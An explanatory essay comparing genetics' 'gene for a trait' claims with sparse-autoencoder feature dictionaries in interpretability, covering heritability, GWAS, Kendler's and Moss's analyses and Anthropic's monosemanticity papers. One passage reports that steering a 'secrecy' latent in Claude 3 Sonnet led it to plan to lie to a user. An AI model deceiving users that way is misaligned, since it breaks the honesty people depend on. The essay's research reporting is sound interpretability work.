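# What the gene-for-a-trait era of genomics can teach about feature dictionaries

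## The basic terms: genes, traits, activations and dictionaries

Many geneticists once hoped to explain human traits and diseases by finding the gene responsible for each. They succeeded for some rare diseases. But they found that most traits are influenced by thousands of small genetic differences, each of which contributes a little and also affects other traits. Researchers who study neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make similar claims. They break a network's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, attach a short description such as "coffee" to each, and call the collection a feature dictionary. Whether these descriptions will need similar corrections depends on how similar the two kinds of claim are, which in turn depends on what each field means by its terms.

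### Genes, variants and height

A gene, in the usual modern sense, is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein or some other working molecule. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word in 1909, before this was known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted a name for the hereditary unit that implied no theory of what it consisted of, so a gene was merely "something" in the reproductive cells that helps to determine a property of the organism. Johannsen also distinguished the genotype, an organism's genetic constitution, from the phenotype, the characteristics that result when genotype and environment interact. A trait is one of those characteristics, such as height, eye colour or a disease.

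People share nearly all of their DNA. A variant is a place in the genome where they differ, or one of the versions found there. Studies most often measure single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are variants that change one letter of the DNA sequence. Since each parent contributes one set of chromosomes, a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. One gene may contain thousands of variants, and many variants that affect traits lie outside genes, often in DNA that regulates how much of a gene's product a cell makes.

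Height makes a convenient example, because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. Geneticists put a number on "strongly" with heritability, the share of a trait's variance in a population that comes from genetic variation. *Open problems in human trait genetics* gives the formula:

H² = Var(G) / Var(P)

Here Var(P) is the variance of the trait across the population, and Var(G) is the variance of its genetic component. Suppose heights in a population have a standard deviation of 7 cm, so their variance is 49 square centimetres. A heritability of 0.7 then means that genetic differences account for about 34 of the 49. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* reports actual estimates for height of about 0.8 from twin studies and about 0.7 from studies of whole genomes. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026)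 gives a newer estimate of 0.744, based on 343,451 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

Heritability describes differences between people. If the heritability of height is 80%, genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height across the population. It does not mean that genes supply 80% of one person's height and diet the rest, a point that *From observational to dynamic genetics* makes with the same example. Heritability can also change without any change in DNA. If every child in the population ate equally well, Var(P) would fall and heritability would rise. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* distinguishes two versions of the statistic. Broad-sense heritability, the H² above, includes all genetic variation. Narrow-sense heritability includes only the effects that add up across variants and leaves out those that depend on particular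 combinations.

Heritability does not show which variants are involved. An older way to find out what a gene does is a knockout, in which researchers disable the gene and see what changes. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, instead uses natural differences between people, as *Beyond Mendel* (2026) explains. For each variant, researchers count how many copies of one version each person carries and estimate how much average height rises or falls with each extra copy, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and ancestry. They test variants across the whole genome, without choosing among them on biological grounds.

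Testing so many variants produces many false positives. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, tested 1,385,132 SNPs. At the usual scientific threshold of 1 in 20, about 69,000 of them would have looked significant by chance even if none had anything to do with height. Geneticists therefore use a threshold of 5 in 100 million, which brings the expected number of false positives well below one. Small effects can pass this threshold only in very large samples. In 2013, *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* referred to samples of tens of thousands of people; Yengo and colleagues had 5.4 million, and found 12,111 independent SNPs that passed. Even then, a hit identifies a region of the genome more reliably than it identifies the variant responsible, because people tend to inherit nearby variants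 together, and a SNP with no effect on height may pass because it is inherited with one that has an effect.

A polygenic score turns these results into a prediction. It multiplies each estimated effect by the number of copies a person carries and adds up the products:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ

If one variant adds 0.2 cm per copy and another subtracts 0.1 cm, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.3 cm higher than someone with neither. Real scores are the same kind of sum over thousands of variants. With the 12,111 SNPs, Yengo and colleagues accounted for 40% of the variance in height in populations of European ancestry, but only about 10–20% in populations of other ancestries.

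### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a particular input, so it changes from one input to the next. A language model computes one such list at every layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A list of d numbers can also be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and most discussion of features relies on this geometric picture.

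Some neurons stand for one thing, but many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers have therefore looked for other units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal effect on it. In practice the structure is usually a direction. The standard example comes from older work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

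If a network stores its features only along directions at right angles to one another, it can store no more features than it has dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than that by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five made-up features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

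Three features in two dimensions make a case small enough to do by hand. Call the features A, B and C, and point their directions at the corners of a triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two coordinates are the activations of the network's two neurons. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C; the second is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Each neuron therefore responds to more than one feature. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. When A alone is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which arises because three features share two neurons. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

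The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU only A and B appear, at half their true strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about three inputs out of ten thousand.

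Larger spaces can hold more features with little interference, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even so, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, since they can arise even in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

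### From activations to labels

In the triangle the directions are known in advance. In a real network nobody has a list of them, and the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the usual tool for finding one. An SAE is a small second network. Researchers train it on activations collected from one place in the network under study, over a large body of text. It has two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

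z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the list b_enc hold numbers that the SAE learns. (Many versions add a constant term to the decoder as well.) Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The columns together are the feature dictionary. It is usually several times longer than the activation. Training adjusts the learned numbers so as to make the following loss small, on average over all the activations:

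loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty. Because no entry of z can be negative, the SAE can lower this penalty only by activating fewer latents or activating them less. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually fix every column of W_dec at length one; otherwise the SAE could halve all of z, double the columns, and reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser.

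In the triangle, an SAE can have A, B and C as both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc, with b_enc at zero. It then produces the readings already worked out. For an input with A alone, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is λ. With λ at 0.1, though, the loss is slightly lower if latent A outputs 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and several newer designs are partly meant to avoid it. One of them, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

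Training uses no concepts, so each latent starts as a direction and a set of activation values, without a label. Researchers label it afterwards by running a large collection of text through the network, picking out the passages on which the latent is most active, and looking for what they share. If the top passages concern espresso, cafés and roasting, researchers label the latent "coffee". When a dictionary has millions of entries, a language model usually reads the passages instead.

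Two kinds of experiment, ablation and steering, then test what the latent does. Ablation removes the contribution of latent i by replacing x with x − zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's direction. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation. Steering adds some amount of the direction, replacing x with x + αdᵢ, whether or not the latent was already active. If ablating the "coffee" latent makes the model worse at completing sentences about coffee, or steering with it brings coffee into a conversation about tax, the latent has some causal role in how the model handles coffee.

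### How the terms correspond

The table pairs the terms of the two fields. No published work appears to set out the pairing in full.

| Genetics | Feature dictionaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variant or gene | Latent | A SNP; the latent with the label "coffee" |
| Trait | Concept or behaviour | Height; coffee as a subject of the text, or talk of coffee in the reply |
| Population | Set of inputs | 5.4 million people; a large collection of web pages |
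| Environment | Context | Childhood diet; the rest of the prompt |

The analogy in the first row is the loosest. A latent has an input side (what activates it) and an output side (what it changes). The label "coffee" may describe either one, and the two need not agree. The link between a gene and a trait has only an output side. Geneticists of the early twentieth century already knew that most genes affect many characters and that many genes affect each character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only causal statement they could justify was that a difference in a gene led to one or more differences in the phenotype. Cells do switch genes on and off in response to signals, so a gene has inputs of a kind, but the statement that a gene affects height doesn't describe them. Ablating a latent is therefore much like knocking out a gene, but a GWAS has no counterpart to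 the usual way of labelling a latent, which is by the inputs that activate it.

Genes are physical units that parents pass to their children, and they exist whether or not anyone maps them. By contrast, an algorithm fits latents to data, and their number depends on the dictionary length someone chose, which is one reason to doubt that latents are real units.

The comparison between populations and sets of inputs is imperfect for a different reason. Each person has their own genome, whereas all inputs pass through the same network and differ only in which latents they activate. Heritability therefore has no exact counterpart. One could compute how much of the variance in a behaviour a set of latents accounts for, but nothing in that calculation corresponds to inheritance. Context includes both the surrounding text, which resembles an environment, and the other latents active at the same moment,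 which are more like the rest of a person's genome.

Few published works compare the two fields, and most do so briefly. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), the interpretability researcher Tan likened trying to make AI safe by working out a network's mechanisms to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. Tan granted that the method is very powerful when it works, but noted that some diseases still resist treatment despite what is known of the genome. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome as a whole to a generative model, a network that produces new examples of the kind of data it learned from. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) trains SAEs on networks that model gene activity in single cells, but does not compare the two fields.

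The fullest discussion is a biology review, *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), which covers what is known about the genotype–phenotype map, the relation between an organism's genes and its characteristics. It distinguishes the map's generative properties (how the genotype produces the phenotype) from its variational properties (how changes in one lead to changes in the other). (In these terms, GWAS, ablation and steering all measure variational properties.) The review cites conflicting evidence about whole organisms. Some studies find a modular structure across large classes of characteristics, while others find that almost every gene affects many characteristics and almost every characteristic depends on many genes.

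Manrubia and colleagues then turn to neural networks, another case in which complex behaviour comes from the interaction of thousands or millions of simple parts. Engineers, they observe, take very little interest in the particular values of a network's weights, and have no way to understand how those values generate its behaviour. Researchers had had some success in finding which feature of an input activates a given neuron, but could say little about how all the weights together produce that activation. Engineers do use a variational property, since training works by measuring how changes in the weights change the network's error. Manrubia and colleagues suggest that biologists might similarly come to understand how organisms vary by studying the evolutionary processes that shaped them, without first learning how thousands of components produce each characteristic.

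In this comparison, the nearest thing to a gene is a single weight rather than a direction in activation space. The comparison uses neural networks to advise biologists, and it predates the use of SAEs on large language models, which Barez and colleagues date to about 2024. A feature dictionary is an attempt to describe a network part by part, which the biologists of 2020 saw no way to do.

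## What it meant to say there is a gene for a trait

The belief that traits have their own genes grew out of real discoveries. Gregor Mendel, an Austrian monk, published his experiments on garden peas in 1866. He crossed varieties that differed in only one or a few characteristics, whereas earlier breeders had crossed whole species and tried to classify the offspring. He also bred enough plants to count the results. When he crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones, every seed in the next generation was yellow. When he bred those hybrids with each other, about a quarter of the seeds were green.

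In modern terms, each plant carries two copies of a gene for seed colour and passes on one at random. If A is the yellow version and a is the green, each hybrid is Aa, and crossing two hybrids gives AA, Aa, aA and aa in equal numbers. One A is enough to make a seed yellow, so one seed in four is green. The return of green after a generation's absence shows that the hybrids passed on something intact, but not what that something does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mendel did not even consider the regularities he found to be laws of heredity, and thought that only experiments could establish whether they held outside peas.

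The biologists who took up Mendel's work after 1900 made bolder claims than he had. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, described the organism in 1902 as a collection of traits: "We can pull out the yellowness and plug in greenness." The psychiatric geneticist Kendler (2005), in *A Gene for...*, sees in this the older theory of preformationism, which held that the egg or sperm already contains the adult's characteristics in miniature. By 1915 an American researcher had reported a Mendelian gene for "nomadism, or the wandering impulse".

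### One gene, one enzyme

Chemistry gave the idea better support. In the early 1900s the English physician Archibald Garrod studied alkaptonuria, a condition in which urine turns black on contact with air. He concluded that a defect in a single gene left his patients without an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction). Geneticists mostly ignored him. The American geneticist George Beadle reached much the same idea in the 1930s without having heard of Garrod's work, as he admits in his Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (Beadle, 1958).

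Beadle and his colleague Boris Ephrussi got there by transplanting eye tissue between the larvae of fruit flies. Two mutants, vermilion and cinnabar, both have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. A vermilion eye that grew in a cinnabar larva took on the normal colour, but a cinnabar eye in a vermilion larva stayed red. Beadle and Ephrussi explained the asymmetry with a sequence of reactions:

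precursor → substance 1 → substance 2 → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the first reaction and the cinnabar mutation blocks the second. A cinnabar larva therefore still makes substance 1, which a vermilion eye can take up and use to complete the remaining reactions. A vermilion larva makes neither substance, so it cannot supply the one a cinnabar eye lacks.

Identifying the two substances took years. Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum decided to work in the other direction, starting from known reactions and looking for mutations that disrupted them. They chose the bread mould *Neurospora*, which needs little more than sugar, salts and one vitamin because it makes everything else itself. They irradiated spores to cause mutations, bred from them, and grew each descendant on a medium rich in vitamins and amino acids. Then they moved a sample to a medium without these extras.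 A strain that stopped growing had lost the ability to make a substance it needed, which they identified by adding the extras back selectively. The 299th spore gave a strain that could not make vitamin B6, and the 1,085th gave one that could not make B1. Crosses with the original mould produced four mutant and four normal spores in each spore sac, the ratio expected if a single gene had changed. Horowitz, a member of the group, stresses in his recollection *Fifty Years Ago* that geneticists could now produce such mutants at will instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up.

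The conclusion, which became known as "one gene, one enzyme", was that each gene has a single primary function, in many cases to determine the specificity of one enzyme. The experiments supported it for many genes and many reactions, but they were not a neutral test, because the hypothesis had led to the experiments, as Beadle made clear, and the procedure could detect only mutants that a dietary supplement would rescue. Beadle and Tatum also did not extend the idea to traits in general. In *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora* (1941), they expected the control of reactions by genes to range from one-to-one relations to "relations of great complexity". They avoided visible characters such as body shape because the chemistry behind them was likely to be too complex to analyse.

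Work on fruit flies had already shown that the number of genes found for a trait depends on which trait is chosen. Geneticists knew of 26 genes that affected eye colour, but only one of them blocked the first pigment reaction, and only one blocked the second.

### Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis

Two inherited diseases later showed a tight connection between one gene and something a doctor can see, which the mould could not. Researchers located both genes by linkage analysis, a method that goes back to Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on fruit flies and doesn't require knowing beforehand what the gene does. Paired chromosomes exchange segments when reproductive cells form, so offspring usually inherit nearby stretches of DNA together, while distant ones are often separated. In a family with an inherited disease, researchers follow markers, which are variants at known positions. If nearly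 all the affected relatives have inherited the same version of a marker, the gene responsible probably lies near it.

Huntington's disease destroys brain cells, usually from middle age onwards. In 1983 researchers traced it to a region of chromosome 4 by studying large families, the largest in Venezuela. Finding the gene itself took another ten years. The gene contains a repeated three-letter sequence, CAG. Most people have fewer than 27 repeats, and people with 40 or more almost always develop the disease. One copy of the gene with that many repeats, inherited from either parent, is enough to cause it. The discovery showed that a change at a single place in the genome could determine whether a person developed a disease decades later.

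Cystic fibrosis, which clogs the lungs and gut with thick mucus, requires two faulty copies of a single gene. Researchers began searching for the gene with no theory of the disease, and identifying it on chromosome 7 in 1989 led them to a mechanism. The gene codes for a channel that lets chloride through cell membranes. When the channel fails, the balance of salt and water is disturbed and mucus thickens.

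*Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* (Dean, 2017) reports that psychiatrists enthusiastically adopted the same methods, but without success. *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness* (Hyman, 2018) explains that linkage analysis works when one or a few variants make a disease very likely in the people who carry them. Its failure allowed researchers to reject the hypothesis that such variants cause the common psychiatric disorders, even in families with several affected members.

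The Human Genome Project set out in 1990, soon after these successes, to read the whole human DNA sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project* records that some molecular biologists objected during the planning years that knowing a gene's sequence would not be enough to reveal its function. But James Watson, who headed the American effort, told *Time* magazine in 1989 that "in large measure, our fate is in our genes". Dean quotes another of the project's goals, which was to let doctors "subclassify diseases and adapt therapies to the individual patient". With Huntington's and cystic fibrosis as the leading examples, it was easy to suppose that a disease would usually trace to one gene, though neither statement requires this. Dean credits genomics with progress against breast cancer, melanoma and hepatitis C, but reports that by 2006 researchers had not clearly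 tied a single variant to any mental disorder.

### Kendler's five tests

During this disappointment, Kendler asked what would have to be true for "X is a gene for Y" to be a fair description. He proposed five criteria: how strong the association is, how specific it is, how little it depends on circumstances, how directly X causes Y, and whether Y is the right level at which to explain what X does.

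Kendler measured the strength of the association between a gene and a disorder with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the disorder for people with a variant divided by the odds for people without it. The odds are the probability of getting the disorder divided by the probability of not getting it. By his account, everyone with the Huntington's mutation who lives long enough develops the disease and nobody else does, so the ratio is infinite. He took 100 as a more lenient standard for a Mendelian gene. The ten pooled analyses he found of single genes and psychiatric disorders gave ratios from 1.07 to 1.57, with a median of about 1.3. If 15% of people without a variant become depressed at some point, about 95% of carriers would at an odds ratio of 100, compared with about 19% at a ratio of 1.3. Severe stressful events had an odds ratio of about 12 for the onset of depression.

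Even an odds ratio of 1.3 was probably too high. Kendler left out pooled analyses that failed to support the original findings. The analyses he included came from candidate gene studies, which test a few variants chosen in advance and whose results for depression later did not hold up. The average odds ratio was 1.08 in the large schizophrenia GWAS that Hyman describes.

Specificity requires that X affect only Y and that only X affect Y. Huntington's disease meets both conditions, but depression meets neither. Genome searches for psychiatric disorders found many weak signals scattered across the chromosomes, rather than the one strong signal that a single responsible gene would have given. A twin study of seven disorders found that major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and phobia shared a genetic factor, and that the differences among the three were mostly environmental. Kendler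 noted that nobody calls a romantic breakup "an environment for depression", though stressful events predict depression far better than any gene he reviewed. He thought people use "for" only with genes because they assume that genes specify the outcome and surroundings merely support it.

Huntington's disease also easily meets the criterion of independence from circumstances, since neither diet nor upbringing prevents it. For depression, twin studies suggested that the overall influence of genes changes with exposure to stressful events. Kendler also cited an interaction between stress and one particular gene. That is one of the candidate gene findings that failed, but the twin evidence does not depend on it. Hyman's account suggests that a gene's effect depends on other genes too, because a single risk variant has no visible effect on depression unless the person also carries enough of the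 others.

To explain causal closeness, Kendler imagined someone removing two feet of hydraulic cable from a jumbo jet. The plane could no longer take off, but few people would call the part "a cable for flying", because too many steps separate it from flight. He was more willing to accept the phrase "a gene for" where the causal chain is short and understood, as when a mutation disables an enzyme and a substance builds up and poisons the body. Cystic fibrosis comes close to this pattern. Huntington's disease, which Kendler did not put to this test, fits less well than its reputation suggests, because researchers know the faulty protein but still dispute how it kills brain cells and why it takes so long. For depression, hardly any of the chain is known.

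The last criterion is that the trait should be a good description of the gene's effect. Kendler imagined a gene whose defects cause intellectual disability so severe that speech never develops. Calling it a gene for language would be a mistake, because the loss of speech is one consequence of a broader disability. Likewise, if a gene for perfect pitch made people fonder of Mozart, "a gene for liking Mozart" would be true in a way but too narrow, since the same gene would presumably affect their enjoyment of Haydn. By contrast, "Huntington's disease" is a good description of what the Huntington's mutation does. Kendler expected genes involved in depression to act on something more basic, such as how the brain processes threats.

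He concluded, with varying degrees of confidence, that psychiatric disorders fail all five criteria. The failure on strength is the best supported, because researchers had searched much of the world for families in which schizophrenia or bipolar disorder followed a Mendelian pattern and had not found them. His conclusions about causal closeness and level of explanation rested largely on how little anyone knew.

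### Gene-P and Gene-D

Kendler kept the Mendelian gene as his standard and showed how far psychiatry fell short of it. The philosopher Lenny Moss thought the standard itself conflated two concepts, which he calls Gene-P and Gene-D in *The Meanings of the Gene and the Future of the Phenotype* (2008).

A Gene-P (P for preformationist) is whatever allows someone to predict a phenotype. A genetic counsellor who speaks of the gene for cystic fibrosis is using this concept. It picks out no particular DNA sequence. Moss counted over 900 documented sequences that could be "the gene for cystic fibrosis", and in each case a normal, working sequence is missing. Similarly, blue-eyed parents pass to their children the lack of a means of making brown pigment. Moss thought it harmless to speak as if they handed down the blueness itself, so long as everyone remembers that this is shorthand for prediction.

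A Gene-D (D for developmental resource) is a gene in the usual modern sense, a particular DNA sequence that the cell uses as a template. Here it is the trait that remains open. Moss's example is the gene for NCAM, a protein on the surface of nerve cells. The gene has 19 coding segments, and cells join different selections of them to make hundreds of versions of the protein. Versions that include the eighteenth segment help to stabilise the connections between nerve cells. Versions that lack it and carry long chains of a sugar-like acid predominate in the embryo, where connections have to keep changing. One gene thus contributes to opposite results, and which result depends on the cell. (Biologists discovered this cutting and joining in the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005). It also complicated the tidy correspondence between one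 gene and one protein.)

Moss accused biologists and popular writers, including Richard Dawkins and Steven Pinker, of conflating the two concepts. BRCA1, for example, is called "the gene for breast cancer". Moss puts the risk at 85% for a woman who has a BRCA1 mutation and a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, so the mutation is a Gene-P for breast cancer. The normal gene is a Gene-D. Its protein helps repair DNA and regulate other genes, is probably present in every cell of the body, and is not specific to breasts. Someone who concludes that this DNA must contain instructions about breasts has attributed both the predictive power of the Gene-P and the definite chemical identity of the Gene-D to one object. Making this mistake for every trait leads people to see the genome as a blueprint. Kaplan (2003), in a review of *What Genes Can't Do*, the book in which Moss first set this out,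 describes the two concepts as legitimate separately but "jointly incoherent".

Moss's view that a Gene-P is almost always an absence may be too strong. In Huntington's disease, the extra CAG repeats produce an altered protein whose presence does harm, and the same short description of the DNA both identifies the mutation and predicts the illness. So Gene-P and Gene-D can coincide, but this has to be shown case by case. Even in this case, the normal gene is no more "for" avoiding Huntington's disease than the normal BRCA1 is for healthy breasts.

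### A gene as something that makes a difference

Dawkins had already given the phrase a more modest meaning in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), and the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher made it precise in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). On their reading, a gene is for X if variation in it makes a difference to X against a normal background. More exactly, one version of a gene is for a form of a trait, relative to an alternative version, if organisms that carry it in a standard environment show that form. In Dawkins's example, finding a variant that causes dyslexia by damaging the brain would be enough to establish that there is a gene for reading. The ordinary version would then be a gene for reading, even though reading also requires schools, eyes and thousands of other genes.

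This stays close to the one causal statement early geneticists could justify, which was about differences. *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships* (2015) interprets headlines about a "longevity gene" the same way, and *The Organism as a System* (2026) does so for "genes for blue eyes". Johannsen, who coined the word "gene", had a similar thought in a 1923 passage that Moss quotes. Morgan's flies remained flies whatever mutations they carried, and Johannsen wondered whether the units of genetics were anything more than local departures from a normal constitution.

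On the modest reading, a gene can be for a trait even if the gene has other effects and the trait has other causes. Mendel's peas did, in this sense, have genes for yellow and green seeds. Evolutionary biologists can speak of a gene for some behaviour, since natural selection needs only inherited differences to act on. A variant that adds 0.2 cm to a person's height also counts as a gene for height, as do thousands of others.

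But defining "for" as making a difference also lets in too much. Kendler's gene for intellectual disability now does count as a gene for language, and *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships* gives the mocking example of a "life gene", a gene whose mutation is lethal. By the same standard, a breakup is an environment for depression. The difference a gene makes also depends on which background is treated as normal. In phenylketonuria, for example, a special diet prevents most of the harm that the mutation would otherwise do. A person who learns that a gene is for X in this sense has learned that swapping one version for another would change X in conditions like the present ones. That's worth knowing, but it doesn't explain what the gene does or how X comes about.

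The careful definition of "for" is also hard to keep to. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues in *Fearless Vampire Conservator* that fallacies about genetic causes follow naturally once people treat genes as carrying meaning. If he's right, defining the word carefully will do little to stop readers from inferring the bolder claim.

### The strong claim

The bolder claim, the one that raised the hopes, has five premises. The list draws on Kendler and Moss, though neither sets it out in this form. It uses the word "unit" so that it can be applied to a latent in a feature dictionary as well as to a gene.

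1. The unit exists. It is a real part of the system, and its boundaries do not depend on the method someone used to find it. A Gene-P can be useful without meeting this condition.
2. The unit has one main effect. Changing it changes the trait and little else.
3. The trait has one main cause. No large number of other units affects it to a similar degree.
4. The effect holds across circumstances, including different environments and different combinations of other units. The modest reading asks only that it hold against a normal background.
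5. The evidence identifies the right unit. The association isn't due to chance, or to a neighbour that travels with the unit. Even the modest reading needs this one.

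## What it means to say a feature stands for a concept

Each of the five premises has a counterpart for feature dictionaries. Someone who reads that a latent stands for coffee may assume all five, including that the latent is a real part of the network and that it concerns little besides coffee. The researchers who labeled it may have meant much less. Two papers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, show what researchers meant by such labels.

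### What Anthropic claimed in 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the layer's activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Their main claim was that latents are much more monosemantic than neurons, meaning that each latent comes much closer to responding to a single concept.

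Bricken and colleagues tried to establish more than this for four latents. The one they documented best is active on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The odds that a token is Arabic are therefore over 3,000 times higher when the latent is active than when it is not. Kendler was willing to accept an odds ratio of 100 for a Mendelian gene. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, yielded a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's Arabic latent. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the four latents for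 concepts a computer can easily recognise, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences.

To measure how interpretable a typical latent was, one team member scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", a judgment it described as very subjective. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer could not guess what the neuron represented. In an automated test, Claude wrote a label for each latent and neuron, then used the label to pick out the tokens that the latent or neuron makes the model more likely to produce. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The latents' labels therefore carried information about their effects, but on average they got Claude only about halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

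Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, although 65% of the latents in the largest never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. One latent became famous under the label "Golden Gate Bridge". To test the label, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations by how well the text matched the label. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

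Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reported latents with labels such as deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Holding a latent for secrecy at five times its maximum activation led Claude to plan to lie to a user. But the paper warned readers not to infer too much from such latents, because knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and both differ from actually lying. A model can learn about treachery from the fiction in its training data. According to the paper, the work "does not show that any features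 are actually useful for safety".

### Four claims in one label

The label "coffee" can mean that a latent activates only on coffee, that it activates whenever coffee comes up, that it changes the model's output in ways related to coffee, or that the network uses it to represent coffee. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Precision measures how far a latent activates only on its concept. It is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the latent activates. (Anthropic's papers call these specificity and sensitivity.) Suppose that 100 passages in a collection of 10,000 are about coffee, and that a latent activates on 20 passages, of which 19 are about coffee:

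precision = 19 / 20 = 95%

recall = 19 / 100 = 19%

Anyone who reads the 20 passages will feel confident about the label "coffee", and the latent rarely activates on anything else. But it misses 81 passages about coffee, perhaps because it responds only to espresso. Ablating it would change nothing on those 81 passages, since it is already inactive there. Other common statistics look good despite these misses. The latent and the label agree on 9,918 of the 10,000 passages, or 99%, because most passages have nothing to do with coffee, and the odds ratio is about 2,300.

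Precision resembles penetrance, the share of a variant's carriers who show the associated trait. Recall resembles the share of people with the trait who carry the variant. A rare mutation can have high penetrance and still explain few cases of a common disease, which geneticists discover by testing patients and finding that few carry the mutation. Researchers usually label a latent by starting from the passages that activate it, which is like studying a mutation only in its carriers.

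Bricken and colleagues checked a random sample of text for misses. Their Arabic latent failed to activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and another latent activated on exactly those five. Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure for more abstract concepts and largely left it to future work. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active on average in each. This is encouraging, but a handful of sentences can't show how often the latent misses the concept.

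Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to recall in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know which passages had failed to activate the latent rated 79% of those passages indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

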